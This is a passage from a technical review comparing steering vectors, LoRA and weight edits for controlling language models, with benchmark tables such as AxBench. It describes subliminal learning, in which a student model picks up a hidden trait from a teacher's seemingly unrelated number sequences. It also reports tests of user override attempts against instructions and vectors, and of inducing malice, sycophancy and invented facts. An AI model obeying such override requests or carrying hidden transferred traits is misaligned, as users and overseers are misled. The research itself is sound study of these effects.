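| ReFT, rank 16, all layers | 0.05% | 11.0% | 0.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26% | 10.5% | 0.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.52% | 9.6% | 0.4 |

The first four results are too close to rank. ReFT, which did so poorly on the earlier tasks, kept up here.

In a reinforcement-learning test on GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 10.2% to 84.7% with the nonlinear adapter, 84.3% with the linear adapter, and 81.5% with LoRA. Answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within that limit. Nonlinearity also made little difference on Winogrande for Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters.

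### Training an adapter and LoRA together

Adila and colleagues found that simply training steering and weight changes together barely helped, though it should help if the two complement each other. Early in training, both updates move in directions that reduce the same remaining error. In Llama, the 50 strongest directions of the two updates were almost identical.

They therefore force the updates apart. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span LoRA's possible outputs, they replace the adapter's output matrix $W_2$ with

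$$(I - V V^\top)\, W_2$$

which removes everything that LoRA could already write. This separation improved accuracy in seven of nine tests compared with plain joint training.

The evidence that joint training exceeds a performance ceiling is weak. The combined method scored highest in only three of the nine cases, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The paper's largest reported gain, 3.8 points, matches the difference between the combined method (88.5%) and rank-8 LoRA (84.7%) for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ. But rank-16 LoRA, which has about as many trained parameters as the combined method, reached 88.4%.

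Adila and colleagues add that their theory applies only to small changes and may fail for large ones. They did not measure speed or memory use, or examine side effects in detail.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight change

Two methods from 2026 calculate a weight change from a steering vector without using gradients. The simplest conversion, adding the vector to a bias, would reproduce steering exactly. Both methods instead make a rank-one change to existing matrices, so the edited model does not behave like the steered one.

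Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, edit individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons. For a component with weights *W* and a steering direction $\hat v$ of length 1, the change is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat v\, \hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top \hat v}{\lVert W^\top \hat v \rVert}$$

Since $\hat k \cdot h$ is proportional to $\hat v \cdot Wh$, the edit rescales what the component already writes in the direction of $\hat v$. The strength $\lambda$ is positive for components that write in that direction on average, negative for those that write in the opposite direction, and zero for those with little connection to it.

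Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, their edits improved on the best steering method by 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many feed-forward neurons.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, edit whole attention output matrices. A task vector is normally the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Adding it strengthens what fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it weakens it. Perin and colleagues calculate a substitute without fine-tuning:

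1. Extract a steering vector for a trait from contrasting answers and scale it to length 1, giving $\bar s$.
2. Record the average input *μ* to the matrix *W*.
3. Split *W* into its singular directions, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. The $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength with which *W* responds to each.
4. Combine the input directions, choosing each sign to agree with *μ*: $q = \sum_i \text{sign}(\mu \cdot v_i)\, \sigma_i v_i$.
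5. Replace *W* with $W + \alpha\, \bar s\, q^\top$.

For an input *x*, the edit adds $\alpha\, \bar s\,(q \cdot x)$. Suppose *W* is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and *μ* = (3, −1). Then *q* = (2, −1), and the average input gives $q \cdot \mu = 7$, a push towards the trait. The input (1, 1) gives 1, and (−1, 1) gives −3, a push away from the trait. The construction guarantees a push towards the trait for the average input but not for every token. The matrix $\bar s\, q^\top$ has the same overall size as *W* (here $\sqrt{5}$), so *α* means roughly the same thing in every layer.

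Perin and colleagues tested the method on three unwanted traits: malice, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The table shows how strongly each method could induce each trait.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, malice | 0.0 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
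| Llama-3.1-8B, invented facts | 17.0 | 61.5 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 3.6 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, malice | 0.0 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, invented facts | 11.5 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 99.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophancy | 4.4 | 90.5 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 60.1 |

The edits changed Llama's MMLU score by at most 0.15 points and lowered its GSM8K accuracy by up to 3.7 points. Fine-tuning still induced malice more strongly in both models.

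Subtracting the edits suppressed the traits even when the prompt asked for them. Llama's trait scores fell from 92–98 to 0.5–15, while steering left them at 54–79. Subtracting all three edits at once brought every score below 2 and kept GSM8K accuracy at 79%, compared with 55% for combined steering. But the coherence of Llama's answers in the sycophancy test fell from 89 to 61 out of 100, and subtracting all three edits lowered Qwen's GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 70%.

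The main comparison gives the weight edits an advantage, because they changed between 6 and 17 layers while steering changed only one. Perin and colleagues therefore repeated part of it with both methods at layer 16 and a range of strengths. The weight edit still induced more of the trait for the same drop in MMLU performance. They attribute this better result to storing the change in the weights, but storage alone cannot explain it, because a program that added $\alpha\, \bar s\,(q \cdot x)$ while the model ran would produce the same text. The edit differs from ordinary steering in that its strength depends on the input.

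Both conversions in these experiments started from extracted vectors. Sun and colleagues' formula works with a steering vector from any source, including a trained one, but a vector trained to work as a constant addition might not remain the best choice after conversion.

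## How much of what training adds can a few vectors reproduce?

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which normally changes all the weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this improvement training can achieve by changing only one constant vector per layer.

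### One vector per layer, trained on rewards

For each problem *x*, the model samples several solutions *y*. A program gives a solution a reward *r* of 1 if it contains the correct answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_v J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(r(y) - b)\;\nabla_v \log P_v(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

where *b* is the average reward of the solutions to that problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

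Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K or MATH and tested on 500 problems from each. They compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and with training all the weights, using the same rewards for all three methods. The table shows percent accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

| Model and problems | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
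| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

In seven of the eight cases, the vectors recovered between 80% and 100% of the gain from training all the weights. In the eighth they beat full training, which Sinii and colleagues attribute to the regularising effect of training so few numbers. On the harder MATH problems, vectors trained on GSM8K also beat full training by 2 to 8 points for three of the four models.

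The very low starting scores inflate these shares. Sinii and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.6% of the GSM8K problems before training, but *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.1% for the same untrained model. The two teams' test conditions differed, and Sinii and colleagues' program gives no reward for a correct answer that isn't in a box. Much of the apparent gain is therefore probably a change of format. If the starting score is 56.1%, the vectors' share of the full gain falls from 94% to about 78%.

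### What the vectors at each layer do

In the follow-up paper *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) examined how such vectors work. They trained on a larger set of mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six tests, including AIME.

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling at temperature 1 | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Untrained, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
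| Vectors at all layers, sampling | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained, sampling | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors almost match full training in both models. But for Llama, always choosing the most likely token gives 70% of the vectors' gain without any training. For Qwen it gives 37%, so the vectors there do much more than make the model favor its most likely tokens.

The researchers also trained vectors one layer at a time. A single vector in the middle of Qwen reached about 40%. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 21%, which the researchers attribute to the normalisation at the start of layer 25.

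A vector at Qwen's last layer raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%. Because no blocks follow it, the vector acts much like a fixed logit offset, and it mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and helped less. The fixed offset that Cohen and colleagues learned from outputs alone also gave only a small gain.

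In Qwen, the vector one layer earlier works mainly through the feed-forward block. It still promotes "To", but also promotes words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early.

The vectors can transfer between related models, though unreliably. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version of that model 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it directly. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

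*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* shows that this works for science questions, code and instruction following as well as mathematics. Vectors trained to imitate a teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning recovered over 85% of the gain from full training on most tasks. Vectors did much worse with teachers trained without reinforcement learning, and some of those runs collapsed.

Constant vectors also did poorly near the output. A small trained gate that varied each vector's strength from token to token improved results at all four late layers tested, but a constant version with the same number of parameters did not. Few blocks remain after these layers to make a constant vector's effect depend on the text.

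Many different sets of vectors can also work well. On science questions, the first set trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5%. An eighth set, forced to be perpendicular to the first seven at every layer, still scored 62.0%. The words a trained vector seems to make more likely are therefore weak evidence of what reward training as a whole has changed.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes weights instead of adding a vector to hidden states, but it shows how small an effective change can be. It replaces each weight matrix *W* with

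$$W' = W + U\,\Sigma \left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right) V^\top$$

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the strongest input and output directions of *W*, usually the top two. The small matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which different layers can share, so there can be as few as one trained number in total. The same numbers still produce a different change in every matrix.

Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the performance of reinforcement learning.

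They also trained on harder problems and averaged accuracy over GSM8K and five more difficult tests.

| Trained numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | – |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| All weights | 55.2% | 59.5% |

For the instruction-tuned model, 13 numbers reproduce about two thirds of the full gain, and 196 reproduce 87%. For the mathematics model, 196 numbers reproduce only 29%.

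Morris and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect correctness, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Over many attempts, details unrelated to correctness average out of the reward signal. The second is that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

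The first explanation cannot account for the small size by itself. Three training passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, can supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, far more than the 208 bits that the 13 numbers hold.

The source of the training text also confounds the comparison between reward and supervised training. Reward training learns from the model's own attempts, whereas the supervised version learns from solutions the model did not write. The vectors in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* kept most of the gain even when trained by supervised imitation of a reward-trained teacher's solutions. So a small update may be enough whenever the target text is close to what the model would already write, with or without a reward.

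### Does reward training select or teach?

If reward training mainly selects behaviour that the model already has, a trained model should rarely choose tokens that had low probability before training. Akgül and colleagues tested this with four pairs of models, each a base model and its reward-trained version. The base model wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems, and at every position they recorded which token the trained model would have chosen given the same preceding text.

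The trained model preferred a different token from the base model at only 1% to 4% of positions. That token was almost always among the base model's five most likely, and on average it ranked second. The paper's text reports no tokens outside the top five, but its results list some, at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. Disagreements between the two models were concentrated where the base model was uncertain.

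They then let the base model write again and replaced its token wherever the trained model would have chosen a different one. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random replacements did not help. But the exact match follows from the procedure, because replacing every token that differs produces the trained model's own solution.

A more informative version used the trained model's tokens only where the base model was uncertain. It changed 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, and it matched the trained model in one pair, came close in another and gave a large improvement in the remaining two. Disagreements where the base model was confident therefore mattered little.

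In both versions, the trained model chose the replacement tokens. Changing 2% of a 500-token solution requires ten choices. If each were between two equally likely tokens, and only one combination led to the right answer, guessing would succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average. A model can therefore need considerable skill to choose well among tokens to which it already assigns high probability.

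To find out whether a model can learn these choices cheaply, Akgül and colleagues developed ReasonMaxxer. It works in four steps:

1. Sample 20 solutions to each of 150 problems from the base model.
2. Keep 50 problems on which some solutions are correct and others wrong.
3. At positions where the base model is uncertain, train a LoRA update to make tokens from correct solutions more likely and tokens from wrong solutions less likely.
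4. At all other positions, penalise any change.

ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six tests from 35.1% to 47.2%, for about $5 of computing. Two published reward-trained versions of the same model scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. ReasonMaxxer samples the model's own attempts only once, scores them, and weights each by how far its score is above or below the average. This makes it closer to a cheap form of reward training, although Akgül and colleagues describe it as free of reinforcement learning.

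The wrong solutions contributed about half the benefit. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 29.8% to 39.8% on MATH-500 when trained on correct solutions alone, and to 50.2% with the full method.

*Label-free steering* (2026) compares two sets of vectors. One was trained on MATH-500 without the correct answers, and the other, a reproduction of Sinii and colleagues' method, was trained on 40,000 other problems with answers. Of the 172 problems fixed by at least one set, 129 were fixed by both. This suggests that both sets brought out the same ability in the base model, though the overlap could also arise because any improvement would probably fix the easiest remaining problems first.

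*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in image generators. These models turn random noise into a picture over many steps, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models. Using the same steering vectors for every prompt recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in six reward-trained models. Vectors trained directly on the reward achieved 104.6% of the gain from weight training for rendering text and 103.6% for a measure of human preference. Vectors were less effective when the aim was to add something new. After LoRA training on pictures of six fictional people, they recovered only 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, less than a LoRA update of the same size.

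### When fine-tuning itself learns a vector

The experiments so far replace a weight change with vectors. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instead found a weight change that has mostly the same effect as adding one vector. They studied subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. For example, they told a teacher that it loves cats, had it write sequences of numbers and filtered out any reference to the trait. A student that started as the same model and trained on 10,000 of these samples then named cats more often as its favourite animal.

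Blank and colleagues extracted a teacher vector, the average change in hidden states that the instruction causes. During the student's training, they measured its alignment with the change in the student's own hidden states:

$$\text{alignment} = \cos(v_{\text{teacher}},\; \Delta h_{\text{student}})$$

A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The alignment rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

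A cosine doesn't measure the size of the change, so the researchers also intervened directly. Undoing the student's shift along its learned direction removed more than half of the trait. Removing the teacher's direction while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences that direct steering could produce more strongly also tended to transfer better (correlation 0.752).

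In further tests, Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with a vector instead of an instruction. The student acquired the vector's direction every time, even when the vector was random. The student's behaviour changed recognisably only if the vector clearly affected the teacher. This result applies mainly to LoRA. With full fine-tuning, students acquired the direction less reliably, and the animal preferences did not transfer.

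In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used extracted vectors to help train the weights. For each training question, they computed the difference between the model's hidden states on the reference answer and on its own answer. They shifted the hidden states in that direction while the model trained on the reference answer, and did not use the vector at test time.

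| Student and test | Ordinary training | With vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 42.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH, trained on long solutions from Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing code | 46.1% | 46.5% |

These results are averages over three runs. Chen and colleagues think that the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers during training, so the weights can mainly learn what makes an answer correct. In support of this, the learned weights changed the hidden states in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector. Keeping the vector at test time lowered accuracy, and training with random vectors hurt performance.

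The choice of training text mattered more than the vector. The same 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 74.8% on GSM8K without any vector when trained on short solutions from another model.

In reinforcement learning, when every attempt at a problem is wrong, all the attempts can get zero weight in the gradient. To address this, Chen and colleagues extracted a direction that separates the hidden states of correct and wrong solutions, and gave wrong attempts more weight the further their hidden states lay along it. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.8% to 84.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 90.8% to 91.0% for Qwen3-4B. Results on code were mixed. Each figure comes from a single run.

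### Easy tests and well-prepared models

The small budgets may be enough more because of the tests and the models than because of reward training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already good at GSM8K's school-level problems. Morris and colleagues' headline result starts from 76%, but their comparison on several tests gives the untrained model 88.2%, a figure they took from another team's evaluation. In that comparison, the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15.

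The base model's earlier training also matters. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B initially averaged 5.6%. ReasonMaxxer raised that to only 8.9%, and a published reward-trained version scored 5.5%.

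Easy tests cannot fully explain the results, because the 13-number update also helped on harder problems and vectors worked for science and code. The explanation that the models were already well prepared is harder to separate from the claim that training selects existing behaviour, since selection requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. Both explanations imply that a few vectors will fail when the model has to learn something new. The poor results with teachers that had not gone through reinforcement learning, and with pictures of unfamiliar people, fit that prediction.

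It remains unclear whether long reward training goes beyond selection. A model that learns to take a rare step reliably can start to solve problems that require several such steps, and those solutions can then earn rewards. The reward-training experiments with vectors used language models of at most 14 billion parameters and compared the vectors with fairly modest training runs. The share of the training gain that vectors recover depends considerably on how strong the training run is. In Akgül and colleagues' study, the two reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.9 and 13.4 points over the base model. Vectors that recovered 90% of the smaller gain would recover only about 40% of the larger one.

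## Do learned vectors steer better than a written prompt?

The main alternative to a vector, besides further training, is a written instruction, which takes a minute to write and needs no training data. Prompts eventually matched Google's trained vectors for Gemini 1.5, and they were far better than LM-Steer at satisfying two constraints at once.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that many later comparisons use. Its concept descriptions come from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A concept can be a topic or a property of the text, such as code with syntax errors. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contain it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers.

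The steered model has to answer everyday requests while working the concept into its answers. The score, which the HyperSteer tests also used, is the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), following the request (*i*) and fluency (*f*):

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero, even though its ordinary average would be 1.33. So if a vector is so strong that the model only repeats the concept's name, the answer scores zero.

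For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten requests. They used five requests to choose the strength and the other five to score it. For the prompting baseline, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and put it before the user's request.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
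| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Extracted vector (difference of means) | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Trained vector, likelihood loss | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Each column has its own list of concepts, so the prompt scores differ between layers too. Fine-tuning did about as well as prompting on the 2B model, but no other method came close to prompting on the 9B model.

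The low scores mean that many answers failed completely. Because the ratings are whole numbers, any answer without a zero scores at least 1. Extracted vectors averaged 0.24 across the four columns, so at least 76% of their answers got a zero on one or more ratings.

The average score can also hide mediocre answers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored AxBench with a minimum rating for fluency and for following the request. When this minimum rose above 1.2 out of 2, scores fell the most for the methods with the strongest steering effects.

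### How ReFT-r1 trains its vector

The last row of the table is puzzling, because ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a constant vector at test time. The two methods differ in training. ReFT-r1 uses one vector *w*, of length 1, both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. The detection score at token *i* is

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

During training, ReFT-r1 averages the *k* highest detection scores in the text and uses the result as the steering strength at every token:

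$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\right) w$$

If *k* is 2 and the two highest scores are 6 and 4, every token receives 5*w*. The loss combines the likelihood of an answer that contains the concept with a penalty on all the other detection scores:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, w) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} |a_i|$$

The penalty encourages *w* to respond to only a few tokens.

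The plain trained vector failed partly because of how it was trained. Bao and colleagues point out that training with a fixed strength of 1 does not produce effective vectors. A later study by several of the AxBench researchers varied the strength at random during training and tuned the settings more thoroughly. With the same likelihood loss, a constant vector in that study scored 0.788 on the 9B model at layer 20, compared with 0.024 in the table.

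### Reference-free preference steering

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS). RePS trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept ($y^c$) and one without it ($y$).

BiPO, the earlier preference method, compares each answer's probability with its probability under the original model. Wu and colleagues suspect that this holds the vector back when the target is unusual. The original model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, for example. RePS leaves out that comparison:

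$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|} \log P_{h+\alpha w}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log P_{h+\alpha w}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the answers' lengths, $|y^c|$ and $|y|$, prevents long answers from counting more. The weight $\beta^+$ is at least 1 and increases with the original model's preference for the ordinary answer:

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log P_0(y \mid x) - \log P_0(y^c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

So the method still uses the original model to set this weight, despite its name.

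A second term trains the same vector to suppress the concept. Instead of subtracting *w*, RePS removes the part of the hidden state that points in its direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With *w* = (2, 0), the state (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), while (−3, 1) stays the same. The term $\Delta^-$ is the same expression as $\Delta^+$, but with the two answers swapped and this edit in place of the addition. The full loss is

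$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta^+) - \log \sigma(\Delta^-)$$

The table shows AxBench scores for RePS and the alternatives.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
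| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The RePS vector beat the prompt in only one column. For the 9B model at layer 20, it closed 59% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the prompt. The vector trained with the likelihood loss achieved more than half of that improvement, so better training procedures mattered at least as much as the preference loss. On the 12B model, the preference loss added only 0.011 to the score.

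The tests of the two Gemma 3 models used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores cannot be compared with those of the smaller models. In those tests, the prompt led by 0.26 on the 12B model and 0.28 on the 27B model.

### Keeping a concept out

Prompts were also better at suppressing concepts. Wu and colleagues rewrote users' requests to invite the concept and reversed the concept rating, so that an answer without the concept got a 2. On Gemma-3-27B, an instruction to avoid the concept scored 1.26, compared with 1.03 for a RePS vector with negative strength.

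The vector did better than the written prompt when users tried to override the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested this on 20 behaviours that a program can check, such as including a telephone number.

| Defence | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, likelihood | 0.728 | 0.700 |
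| Vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following a user's request to ignore earlier ones. The vector is not part of the text, so the user's message cannot refer to it. In a second test with longer override attempts on the 12B model, the vector did about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message and much better than one placed before it. But the model sometimes revealed instructions placed after the message. The override attempts in both tests targeted written instructions, so the results do not show how well a vector would resist an attacker who prepares for it.

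### Sparse autoencoders retested

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded to the poor AxBench scores of sparse autoencoders with a rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, whose subtitle says that these autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. With the features they selected, the autoencoders came close to AxBench's LoRA score, which is well above the score for extracted vectors, but remained below prompting.

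Jørgensen and Hansen changed several parts of the test:

- **Labels:** AxBench relied on descriptions that a language model had written for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature to the user-chosen tag that best fits the posts where it is active.
- **Selection:** They kept only the 50 best matches, after removing rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output.
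- **Steering:** They fixed the feature's activation at a set value instead of adding its direction to the hidden state.
- **Strength:** They chose the strength separately for each feature. They describe this as a departure from AxBench, but the AxBench paper reports choosing a strength for each concept too.

The selected features also steered better than random ones under their old labels, so selection alone helped. Checking for direct effects on the output made only a modest difference.

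The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, not the new ones. The new concepts are tags such as "baseball", which are easier targets than many of the original descriptions. Prompts also scored higher on the tags, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend the method for production use and call it "controlled damage" to the model.

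### Training vectors to copy a prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a written instruction changes a model's hidden states. They ran the model on the same answer with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas a constant vector adds the same change at every token.

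They therefore trained edits whose strength depends on the hidden state:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot u + b)\, z$$

Here *z* is the direction, and *u* and *b* determine how strongly each token moves. One version of the training minimises the squared difference between the steered hidden states and those the instruction produces. LIVE matches only the output probabilities a prompt produces.

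The table gives AxBench scores for the concepts from layer 20.

| Edit | Training target | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | Answers | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Constant vector, one layer | Hidden states | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | Answers | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | Hidden states | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Varying strength, all layers | Hidden states | 0.871 | 1.120 |
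| Written prompt | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Steering with one constant vector at every layer beat the prompt on the 2B model and almost matched it on the 9B model. Varying the strength from token to token added less than using all layers did. With varying strength, steering beat the prompt on the 9B model by a small margin, 0.045, which may come partly from choosing the best strength for each concept, an adjustment the prompt did not get. On the 2B model, varying the strength also made answers noticeably less relevant to the request.

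Constant vectors can work even though they act so differently from a prompt, because later layers partly correct the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, applying a vector at one layer initially left the hidden states further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. A few layers later, they were closer to the prompted ones than without steering.

The results for personality traits were similar. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards malice, sycophancy and inventing facts, and compared the methods at the point where steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones. In two of the models, constant vectors at all layers brought out the traits more strongly than prompts did.

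### Exact instructions

Written instructions have a clearer advantage when the request is precise. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested 12 kinds of formatting instruction, using a program to check the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that complied. All the vectors in the table come from training on answers.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
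| No instruction, no vector | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Written instruction | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction and constant vector, one layer | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 91.5 |
| Instruction and varying strength, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

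A constant vector at one layer did almost nothing by itself in three of the four models, but it improved compliance by 6 to 16 points when added to a written instruction. The strength was fixed at 1, so the vector might have done better alone with a tuned strength.

Five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections. A vector trained for "divide the answer into sections" does not specify whether to write two or three. A developer could train a separate vector for each number, but a prompt only requires changing one word. When these five kinds are excluded, the edits with varying strength at all layers beat the written instruction in three of the four models.

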